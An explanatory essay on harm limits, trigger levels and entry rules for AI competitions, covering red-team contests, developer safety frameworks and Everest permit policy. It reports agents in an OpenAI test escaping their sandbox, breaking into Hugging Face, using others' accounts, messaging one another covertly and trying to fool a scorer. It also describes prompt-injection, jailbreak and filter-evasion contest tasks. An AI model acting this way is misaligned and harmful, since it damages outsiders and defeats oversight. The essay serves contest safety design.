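# Stopping rules and harm limits for AI competitions and leaderboards

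## How AI competitions and leaderboards work and how they can cause harm

In AI competitions, people enter AI systems, or attack them, for prizes and standing. Leaderboards publicly rank AI systems or teams by score. Companies, foundations and government agencies run them to measure what AI can do and to find its faults. Some of the skills that win, such as breaking into computer networks, could hurt people who have no part in the event. Organisers can guard against this with a harm limit, which is an outcome or level of dangerous ability that the contest must not produce, reward or publish. They can also set stopping rules, which are conditions fixed in advance that end a run, an entry or the whole event.

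A capability competition ranks AI systems, or teams using them, by how well they perform a task. ARC Prize 2026 offered $2 million for progress on puzzles and small interactive games that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of one track scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

A red-team competition pays people to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the faults. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the enemy, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Entrants hid instructions in material an agent would come across while working,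 such as a web page or a forum post, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Organisers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts in one earlier challenge.

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a running table of scores, with margins of error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site, then called Chatbot Arena, had become the usual standard for comparing models and strongly influenced the industry and the press.

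### The case for holding them

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues for red-team competitions mainly because a fixed list of test attacks doesn't adapt as attackers do. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Entrants saw the models only under random names, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) says was meant to prevent bias in their choice of target.

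In the contest, attacks that beat the sturdier models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse, and some families of attack worked across many models and settings. A developer testing only its own model would probably miss these patterns. CAISI receives the attack data and plans to use it in its own tests. Contests can also find faults in ordinary software. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the AI systems entered in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 real vulnerabilities.

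CAISI is a partner in the work it praises, and the number of successful attacks doesn't show how many faults were repaired. There is some sign of repair. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that in 2024 clever entrants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and that developers have since made them much more robust. But he sells the testing, and developers were spending heavily on defences anyway. The argument that contests find faults before attackers do seems sound to the extent that people who can fix each fault learn of it before people who would exploit it, and a contest run without regard to this order loses most of its justification.

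### Why rank pushes entrants towards the edge

In one of its contests, Gray Swan paid $500 each to the 20 people who found the most faults of a certain kind, and offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten with the most successful attacks. Whoever came 21st got none of the $500 prizes, however close they were to 20th. When rewards depend on outranking other entrants, using a slightly more aggressive tactic than a rival can decide who gets the prize.

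Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, put this incentive into a formula. With a single skill to compete on, it reduces to

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) - c(x_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the payoff to developer $i$ among $N$ developers, $\theta_i$ is the ability of its model, $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$ is its chance of beating rival $j$, which rises with the gap in ability, and $c(x_i)$ is what the developer spends. The formula has no term for damage to outsiders. Raman and colleagues did not need one because they were studying whether rival models become alike, but the formula also fits a contest without safety rules, where damage to outsiders does not reduce the developer's payoff.

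A risky tactic can pay for a team even if it leaves everyone taken together worse off. Suppose a tactic raises a team's chance of winning a $100,000 prize from 10% to 30% but has a 1% chance of doing $5 million of damage to strangers. On average, the team gains $20,000, its rivals lose $20,000 between them, and the strangers lose $50,000. If the rivals copy the tactic, the team loses its advantage and the danger to strangers multiplies.

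In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race over several rounds. A "Safe" choice moved a player one step. An "Unsafe" choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased that player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither preregistered prediction held. Players chose "Unsafe" about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

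In an analysis the researchers ran after those failures, the rival's last move did predict Unsafe choices. Other things equal, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but that finding is fragile because it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. It does fit older tournament studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, in which people took more risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the reward. Near the end of a competition, a team in thirtieth place probably poses as much risk as the leader.

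In the experiment, the setback always fell on the person who took the risk, which limits how well its results apply here. People might take more or less care when strangers would bear the harm.

### Four routes to harm

A contest can hurt outsiders in four ways: an AI agent acts on real systems during the event, an entrant obtains dangerous material, the published results show people how to gain a dangerous ability or draw attention to it, or the ranking speeds up a race between developers.

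The clearest case of agents acting on real systems came from an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which a model must exploit flawed software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that linked their isolated environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also used four accounts belonging to other people on four other services.

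OpenAI at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, read the agents' transcripts and disagreed. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get past, so the intrusion gained them no points. The agents did this without a prize or a rival team, whereas a contest has both, and its human entrants may prefer not to look closely at how their agent is winning.

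Entrants can obtain dangerous material by succeeding at a competition's task. Dziemian, in *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, advertised $40,000 for getting models past their restrictions and invited hackers to try for "a bomb recipe or a fake news article". Anyone who got the recipe would see it before a judge did. Kahn reports that Gray Swan now uses only models with their protections on in public contests, and keeps unprotected models for private events with vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the public contests pay entrants to get past the protections. A recipe from a 2024 chatbot may have added little to what a library holds, but the same contest with a much more capable model could give entrants more dangerous information.

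Published results can teach people how to repeat what the winners did. ARC Prize requires competitors to release their code and methods before they receive official scores, which is a sensible rule for puzzles. A hacking contest with the same rule would give the winning tool to everyone, including people planning attacks. Results can also advertise an ability without explaining it. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for testing attacks. Anyone planning a break-in could learn from that which models to try. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) promoted their own agent with results from five hacking contests and said they had cut the cost of running it from $5,940 to $119 per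 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes). Defenders read the same announcements, and some will patch their systems sooner because of them.

The effect on the race between developers is the hardest to demonstrate. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba followed within about two months with models that narrowly beat its scores, often by one or two percentage points. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) calls this a "leaderboard arms race". Raman and colleagues found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail, and that the top of the leaderboard is getting more crowded. Low scores bother developers. After a poor result on an ARC Prize test, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

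None of this shows how much developers were responding to rankings rather than to customers and investors. Models released within weeks of R1 were probably in training before it appeared. Still, some organisers want to speed up AI development. One of ARC Prize's stated goals is to "accelerate the discovery of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. Whether that acceleration is harmful depends on whether safety work can keep up.

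### Freediving, boxing and Everest

Human contests were dealing with rewards for going further long before AI competitions were. In competitive freediving, where divers go as deep or as far as they can on one breath, a dive counts only if the diver completes a short sequence of actions on surfacing. Boxing authorities temporarily bar boxers from fighting after a knockout or head injury. Climbers on Everest need a government permit before they set out.

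The main difference from AI contests is who bears the risk. A diver, boxer or climber mostly risks their own life and has agreed to do so. A boxer also endangers an opponent, and a climber may endanger guides and rescuers, but these people take part in the activity and know its dangers. The people an AI contest might harm are mostly outsiders, as Hugging Face was to OpenAI's test, who never agreed to the risk and may not know the contest exists.

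This makes limits on AI contests easier to justify than limits in sport. People can object to a rule that stops a diver from going deeper on the grounds that adults may risk their own lives, but that objection does not apply to a rule that protects strangers. But the limits are harder to keep, because a team whose agent is attacking someone else's server lacks the fear that holds a diver back even where the rules are poor. The harm is also harder to see. Judges can see a freediver lose consciousness at the surface, whereas OpenAI did not connect its own models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

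### An example contest

In a hypothetical contest, forty teams each enter an AI agent that attacks isolated copies of widely used software. A team scores when its agent exploits a flaw, and the highest total wins. Each team gets four runs a day for 25 days, for a total of 4,000 runs across all teams. The size is realistic because Hack The Box's 2026 hacking competition had 93 accounts set aside for AI agents across 54 teams, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026).

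The contest's only safety rule at first is that the copies are isolated, and all four routes to harm are open. An agent could escape its copy and reach the internet. A team could leave with a working attack on a program that hospitals run. The organiser could publish the winning agent, and the companies whose models powered the top teams could use the leaderboard in their advertising and rush to release their next version. Later sections add the missing rules one at a time.

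The number of runs matters as much as the risk in each run. If one run in 1,000 ends with an agent outside its copy, the organiser should expect four escapes in 4,000 runs, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is still about 33%. To bring it below 1%, the organiser would need isolation that fails less than once in roughly 400,000 runs, and 4,000 runs are far too few to verify that.

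These figures assume that the runs are independent, and they may not be. Forlini reports that in the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to work separately left one another messages in a shared software store, and that within hours of one agent finding a way to extract files from the company, hundreds were using it.

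## Setting the harm limit and a trigger level below it

The organiser of the example contest fears that someone will use an attack developed during the event to shut down a hospital. A rule against "attacks that endanger hospitals" would be little help, because nobody watching on day 12 could tell whether an entrant had broken it. The organiser has to work backwards from the feared harm to something a judge can measure during the contest.

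### From a feared outcome to a number

The organiser first needs to describe a harm specific enough to argue about, such as a hospital's computers going down because of an attack that a team or its agent worked out in the contest. The organiser then names the ability needed to cause that harm. If the hospital's software is reasonably well kept, this is probably the ability to find a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and write a working attack on it, without a person's help. Google DeepMind sets its own limits in much this way. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and define the limit as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it.

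Next, the organiser needs a test. It could plant flaws in programs written for the purpose, pay skilled people to find and exploit them, and record how long each flaw takes. An AI system's score could then be its time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Suppose security experts advise that attacking the kind of software hospitals run takes a skilled person about 40 hours. The organiser would set the harm limit at a time horizon of 40 hours, with a lower trigger level at which it must act. The 40-hour figure is invented, and in a real contest it would be the number most worth debating.

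A 50% success rate is a lax standard when one success is enough to do the damage. Each team in the example contest gets 100 runs. If its agent has only a 1% chance per run of completing a 40-hour attack, the team has about a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the runs are independent. That agent's time horizon could be well under 40 hours. An organiser who worries about a single success should either measure which tasks a system can complete once in a hundred attempts or set the limit well below the experts' figure.

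Limiting harm during the event takes fewer steps. The organiser can forbid agents to contact any computer outside their isolated copies, and can check network logs to see whether one did. Working from a harm to the ability needed to cause it, and then to a test of that ability, is for damage that happens after the event, when an entrant has left with something dangerous.

### What AI developers do at their thresholds

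Since 2023, AI developers have published limits on dangerous abilities in documents called safety frameworks. Their promises about what they will do on reaching a limit vary a good deal. Eight of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting development.

Google DeepMind defines a "critical capability level" as one at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The April 2026 version of its framework also introduced "tracked" levels in some areas, for harm that is significant but less than severe. The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach that level between full assessments. After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If a model reaches a critical level for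 misuse, Google DeepMind won't release it until an internal body has accepted a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable and the company has judged the model secure enough against theft. It can continue to develop the model and use it internally without meeting these conditions.

The weak point is that Google DeepMind assesses its own work. If staff decide after an alert that the model is still far from the critical level, their plan may include moving the alert threshold. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the reliance on internal judgment.

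OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it must also have such safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical.

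In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The Hugging Face break-in also prompted these steps, so they don't show what the threshold would have achieved alone. By 1 September, OpenAI had restarted the large run, confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was also rewriting its safety framework.

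Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has loosened its promise to pause. Its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. For example, when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters and access controls.

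Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, and its own are weaker than theirs. Anthropic explains these conditions by saying that a developer that stops alone may leave the least careful companies to set the pace. None of the policy's four thresholds concerns hacking, so the organiser of the example contest could not use one.

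Anthropic's argument applies only partly to contests. A rival could run an event that a cautious organiser turns down, but an organiser who replaces a set of tasks loses some weeks of work, whereas a developer that pauses may lose its place in the industry. Organisers can therefore adopt a firmer rule than any of these companies has. OpenAI's August announcement offers a good standard of evidence: act when nobody can rule out that a system has reached the level. Organisers should also write the response into the rules before entries open, and forbid raising the trigger level during an edition.

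Competition organizers should probably set the harm limit lower than developers do. A developer might not count an attack that closes one hospital for a weekend as severe harm, but it would still be a terrible result for a competition.

### Proxy tasks and whether they track the danger

Measuring a dangerous ability directly can create the danger. If an organiser asks an agent to break into software that hospitals use and the agent succeeds, a working attack on that software now exists. Organisers can avoid this with a proxy task, a harmless task meant to need the same ability as the dangerous one. A proxy task can use flaws planted in invented programs or old flaws that the makers have since repaired.

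A proxy can stop being informative, as OpenAI found when it tested Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model develops attacks on flaws that are already public. A perfect score can't show how much more a model could do, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a private version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages.

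While attacking those known flaws, Astra found and used two that nobody had reported, and OpenAI had to start disclosing them to the people who maintain the software. Experts also watched Astra break through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system before OpenAI settled on the Critical rating. OpenAI therefore relied partly on the kind of dangerous test that a proxy is supposed to make unnecessary. A contest that uses real software needs a way to report new flaws to the software's makers from the first day, even if every task concerns a known flaw.

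A system could fail the proxy and still be dangerous, or pass because it had seen the answers. Critics of proxies can also point to Anthropic's experience. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because it judged that they could miss emerging risks or set off alarms too early. Anthropic (2026) also records that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. By February 2026 the company was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached a threshold for AI research ability without assessments "more subjective than we would like".

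A proxy can be useful as an alarm even if it is a poor measure of danger. The organiser should act on a high score but should not treat a low score as proof that a system is safe. Before the contest, a few vetted specialists can run several systems on both the proxy and the real task in a sealed setting. If any system manages the real task while scoring below the trigger level on the proxy, the organiser needs a different proxy or a lower trigger level. This won't catch every failure, but it tests whether the proxy gives early warning instead of assuming that it does, and a false alarm is much less damaging to a contest than to a company with a product to sell.

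The reply is weaker when entrants have a reason to do badly. A team may make its agent underperform on a qualifying test if a high score would bar the agent, but the same team wants to score as high as it can in the contest itself. Organisers should therefore check the contest scores against the trigger level, as well as the results of any earlier test.

### What the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge paid for

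Proxies matter even more in a red-team competition, because the organiser pays entrants to cross a line and they must be able to do so without hurting anybody. Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, which ran for three weeks in May 2025 with $20,000 in prizes, met that standard in some but not all of its tasks.

In the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge, entrants tried to make eight anonymous AI models plan harm in their reasoning, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The subjects included biological attacks, sabotage of infrastructure and AI systems escaping control. Gray Swan (2025) announced that a harmful plan would count as a success even if the final answer looked innocent. An attack had to work in all of several test cases to succeed. Croft's *Inside the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* reports that 4,389 of the 64,844 submissions succeeded.

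Much of this was harmless because no real patients or users were involved. In one scenario, entrants tampered with an AI medical adviser's instructions so that it would recommend a lethal dose of certain drugs. The same attack on a working product could kill someone, so the winning attacks needed to be kept secret. Gray Swan barred entrants from sharing attacks until 30 days after the event. That gives developers some time for repairs, but the ban ends whether or not they have finished.

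Unlike the other three types of task, "covert information smuggling" required entrants to get a model to give them harmful information in pieces while evading the filters on its output. Gray Swan was paying for the information itself, and a real person read it. Entrants could also watch the models' reasoning as it appeared, and Croft writes that models listed harmful ingredients or outlined attack steps there while refusing in their final answers.

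Entrants banned from sharing what they had learned from a model would still know it. As in the 2024 contest that invited bomb recipes, the main protection was probably the models' limited knowledge, and an organiser can't count on that with newer models.

In a safer version, the organiser could replace the real secret with a made-up recipe for a made-up substance, instruct the model not to reveal it, and pay whoever extracts it. Entrants would need much the same skill, but the recipe would be useless to them. However, a model may reveal an invented secret more readily than information its developer has trained it to refuse to give, so the results might make the model look less secure than it is. Developers could reduce this difference by training the contest's model to treat the invented subject as forbidden, but this would take time, and entrants would then be attacking a slightly different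 model from the one the public uses.

The results also show how much a trigger level depends on what the organiser counts. Successes came to about 7% of submissions but only about 0.7% of the 606,345 replies the models gave, since there were roughly nine replies for every submission. An organiser who promises to act at an attack success rate of 5% therefore has to say whether that means 5% of submissions or 5% of replies. The rules must also say whether an attack has to work once or in every test case to count as a success.

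### Why the trigger needs a margin

Organisers often fix their tasks months before a contest, while AI systems keep improving. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of interactive games, is harmless but shows how fast scores can rise. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An organiser who had set a 50% trigger in March and planned to check again after a year would not have noticed in time that a model had passed it. The two November scores also show that a standard setup can understate what entrants will achieve, since they will use whatever setup suits their system best.

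Time horizons make it possible to calculate a margin. METR's researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If $L$ is the harm limit, $m$ the number of months between fixing the tasks and holding the contest, and $d$ the doubling time in months, the trigger level $T$ is

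$$T = \frac{L}{2^{m/d}}$$

If scores double every 3.6 months and the organiser fixes the tasks six months ahead, scores will grow by a factor of $2^{6/3.6}$, or about 3.2, before the contest. Dividing a 40-hour limit by the unrounded factor gives a trigger level of about 12.6 hours. A system that scores 12.6 hours when the organiser fixes the tasks should have successors that score about 40 hours by the contest.

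Public models, at 27 hours, are already well past that trigger. On this trend they will pass 40 hours in about two months and reach about 86 in six. If teams can change models during the contest, the wait also runs to the contest's last day. In the example contest, that adds 25 days and lowers the trigger to 10.8 hours.

The calculation treats the time horizon as exact, but it is an uncertain estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate is just below the 12.6-hour trigger, but the top of the interval is far above the harm limit. METR has since added harder tasks, partly because models could complete nearly all of the old ones. An organiser who states a limit in hours should therefore name the set of tasks used to measure it.

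*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the time horizons are much less certain than the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, and an error of that size would put the trigger between about 11 and 14 hours. The horizons depend on how long people take to do each task, which varies from person to person. A systematic error as large as that variation would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The error would cancel out if the harm limit came from the same timed tasks, but the 40 hours in the example come from experts' guesses about a different job. A cautious organiser would therefore also divide the trigger by 2.3.

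| Tasks fixed ahead by | Growth during the wait | Trigger level | Trigger level allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 4.0 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 12.6 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 22.4 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33.0 hours | 14.3 hours |

These figures are illustrative and come largely from software tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Hacking tasks are easy to check, because the attack either works or fails, so progress on them could plausibly be as fast as on other software tasks. The organiser of a contest in persuasion or laboratory planning would need a trend from that field, and there may not be a good one.

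Anthropic's early policy called for a similar margin, a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It removed the number in 2024 because the science could not support a confident figure. The same criticism applies to 12.6 hours, which looks more precise than it is. But a rough figure set in advance is better than leaving the organiser to decide shortly before the event, with sponsors waiting and teams already entered.

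### What to do when a system reaches the trigger

In the example contest, the strongest public models already exceed the trigger level before the first team signs up. The organiser can set easier tasks, shorten the gap between finalising the tasks and running them, or close the category.

If the organisers set easier tasks, so that none would take a skilled person more than ten hours, no team needs to produce a 40-hour attack to win. The ranking will be less informative, because the best agents will solve nearly everything and their places will depend on speed or cost. Easier tasks also don't make the agents less capable. An agent that could carry out a 40-hour attack might still use that ability to get out of its isolated copy, so this response helps limit the attacks teams take home but does little to prevent escapes.

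Shorter gaps between editions let the organiser update the tasks more often, so a smaller margin is enough. Fixing tasks one month ahead gives a trigger of 33 hours, which is above today's 27 if the organiser ignores measurement error. On the current trend, the measured figure will reach that trigger in about a month. Frequent updates are also hard on the people who write the tasks. Anthropic used to run full assessments every three months but lengthened the interval because its teams had too little time to improve the tests. An organiser could avoid this problem by writing several sets of tasks early, at different levels of difficulty, and choosing between them in the last few weeks using the latest measurements.

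Closing the category is the safest response for the contest, but it also gives up the most benefit. It makes sense where one success could be catastrophic and nobody has a harmless proxy for the task, as with designing a new pathogen. The case for closing a hacking category is weaker, because attackers can use the same public models whether or not the contest takes place, and closing it would stop outsiders from finding faults that the makers could fix.

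For the example contest, the best choice is probably to keep the isolated copies but use older versions of the software, with flaws that the makers have since fixed, and to pick the difficulty in the final month. An agent may still find a flaw that is also in the current version, as Astra found new flaws while working on old ones. The organiser can check for this by trying every successful attack on a sealed copy of the current version. If an attack works there, the team has an attack that could be used against a real hospital, and the contest has reached its harm limit regardless of the time horizons.

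## Deciding who may enter, and what Everest permits show

The organiser of the example contest has a harm limit and a set of tasks, and must now choose which teams to admit. Some applicants will be careless with their agents, and one or two may want a working attack more than the prize. Nepal has faced a similar decision for decades. It sells permits to climb Everest, and has tried more than once to make people prove themselves on a lower peak before they can buy one.

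### Whether the permits were for safety or revenue

Nepal kept foreigners out for decades or longer, as the climber and Everest blogger Alan Arnette (2026) notes, so permission to climb was probably at first part of permission to enter the country, rather than a way to protect climbers or raise money. By 1978 the law mentioned both motives. The preamble to the Nepal Law Commission's *Tourism Act, 2035 (1978)*, which still governs climbing, refers to the health and interests of tourists and the economic interest of the general public.

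In the mid-1990s the government required Everest climbers to have climbed a lower peak first. Prasain, in *Everest to no longer be anybody's climb*, dates the rule to 1995–96 and gives the height as 6,000 metres. Arnette gives 6,000 metres in one article and 6,500 in another. In the second, he places the rule in the late 1990s and describes it as a response to deaths and bad press. If Prasain's date is right, the rule may have come before the storm that killed eight people on Everest in May 1996.

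The aim seems to have been safety. Ang Tshring Sherpa, a former president of the Nepal Mountaineering Association, told Prasain that the government wanted climbers to be ready for the dangers of an 8,000-metre mountain. But the number of climbers fell sharply, expedition companies and foreign mountaineers complained, and the government withdrew the rule within a couple of seasons.

Rules that bring in money have lasted better. In September 2025 Nepal raised the spring permit fee for foreigners from $11,000 to $15,000. ExplorersWeb's *The End of an Era?* predicted that the increase would hardly affect wealthier clients, and the following spring Nepal issued a record 495 Everest permits. By Arnette's count, Nepal had collected $8.47 million in climbing fees by 1 June 2026, including $7.2 million from Everest. At the old price, the same Everest permits would have brought in at most $5.4 million.

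The amended regulations also require climbers to hire one guide for every two people on any mountain above 8,000 metres. This could save lives, and it creates work for Nepalis. But a guide can't do much for a client who refuses to turn back. Two Indian climbers died in May 2026 while descending from the summit, and Arnette cites reports that both had felt unwell on the way up.

The Integrated Tourism Bill, the latest attempt at an experience rule, would limit Everest permits to people who have climbed a peak of at least 7,000 metres in Nepal. The upper house passed it on 9 February 2026, according to The Kathmandu Post (2026). The lower house sent it to a committee on 8 July, and two weeks later The Kathmandu Post's *Lawmakers seek tougher Everest climbing rules with 263 amendments to Tourism Bill* (2026) reported that 58 lawmakers had proposed 263 amendments. The committee was still hearing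 from the tourism trade on 24 August, according to B360's *Stakeholders urge inclusion of insurance, fake rescue controls in Tourism Bill* (2026). In September Arnette wrote that the rule was not in force and probably would not be in time for spring 2027.

Ministers have given several reasons for the bill. In February the tourism minister told the upper house that the bill would strengthen safety and environmental standards, and Nepal's top court had already ordered the government to find ways to prevent deaths and keep the mountains clean. By July a new minister was emphasising crowding on Everest, according to the Nepali newspaper Kantipur (2026).

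ExplorersWeb's *Changes to Nepal Laws Threaten Stricter Everest Rules, Higher Costs* suggests the rule may have a commercial motive. Its best evidence is that the qualifying peak has to be in Nepal, which a rule concerned only with ability would not require. Climbing K2, the world's second-highest mountain, would not qualify someone, but climbing Himlung, a 7,126-metre Nepalese peak that Arnette lists among the safest and easiest of its height, would.

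The treasury would probably lose money, though. Arnette expects permits to fall by 40 to 60% if Nepal enforces the rule as written, which would cost it $3 million to $4 million a year in Everest fees. Nepali Times reports that Nepal cut the permit fee for some remote peaks, including Himlung, to $400. The government would have to sell 7,500 permits at that price to make up $3 million. Business for local guides could explain why the peak must be in Nepal, but state revenue poorly explains the rule as a whole.

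Safety seems to have been a real reason for proposing experience rules, but money has had more influence on which rules survive. Nepali Times goes further and claims that Nepal never fully implements a rule that would reduce revenue. An AI contest that depends on entry fees, or on sponsors who want a crowded leaderboard, has the same problem. Its organiser can reduce the temptation to relax the entry rule by fixing it before applications open and by agreeing with sponsors on a sum that stays the same however many teams get in.

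### Deaths on Everest without an experience rule

Eighteen people died on Everest in 2023, the most in any season. Eight died in 2024, five in 2025 and five in 2026, according to Arnette. The average since 2010 is about seven a year.

Nepal had no experience rule in any of these years. If it had introduced one after the 2023 season, the fall to eight deaths and then five would have seemed to prove that the rule worked. Governments and organisers tend to tighten rules after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they do. Likewise, if an AI contest adds identity checks after an escape and then has a quiet season, the checks may look effective even if they did nothing.

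Denali in Alaska has a milder entry rule. Since 1995 the US National Park Service has made climbers register in advance, which gives rangers time to warn them about the dangers, but it does not require them to have climbed another peak first. In a 2008 paper, *Mountaineering Fatalities on Denali*, McIntosh, Campbell and colleagues reported that deaths fell by 53% after registration began. The deadliest year was 1992, with 11 deaths, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The drop is still better evidence than Nepal has for its own proposal, and it favours a mild rule that turns few people away.

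The 2026 deaths also show that an experience rule might do little to prevent deaths. Only two of the five people who died, the Indian climbers, had gone to the summit. The other three were Nepalis who died on the way to base camp or lower on the mountain. A test for paying clients would probably not have affected them.

### What the records show about experience and crowding

Huey, Carroll and colleagues (2020), in *Mountaineers on Mount Everest*, give the most direct evidence on whether an experience rule would save lives. They used the Himalayan Database, which draws on decades of interviews with expeditions, to compare 1,916 people who first attempted Everest between 1990 and 2005 with 3,408 who did so between 2006 and 2019. They counted only spring climbs on the standard routes from Nepal and China, and left out hired workers, whose records are less complete. They also excluded 2014 and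 2015, when an avalanche and then an earthquake closed the Nepal side of the mountain.

The share of climbers who reached the summit roughly doubled, from about 33% to about 65%, and the death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference in death rates at least this large would turn up about 4.6% of the time (p = 0.0456), just inside the usual 5% cut-off. The death rate fell from 1.9% to 0.5% among women and from 1.7% to 1.1% among men, but neither fall was statistically significant alone. Climbing Everest has probably become somewhat safer for clients, though the evidence is thin.

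Experience does not explain the improvement, since a smaller share of the later climbers had attempted another peak in Nepal or on its border (about 31%, compared with about 38% of the earlier group). Huey and colleagues suggest that better weather forecasts, fixed ropes along much of the route and improved equipment may have helped. These protect climbers regardless of their experience.

In each period, experienced climbers reached the summit more often than others. In the later period, 67.6% of them succeeded, compared with 61.5% of the others, and the advantage had shrunk since the 1990s. But experienced climbers were no less likely to die. Huey and colleagues cite a survey of all Nepalese peaks and a study of elite climbers on 8,000-metre mountains, which also found no link between experience and death.

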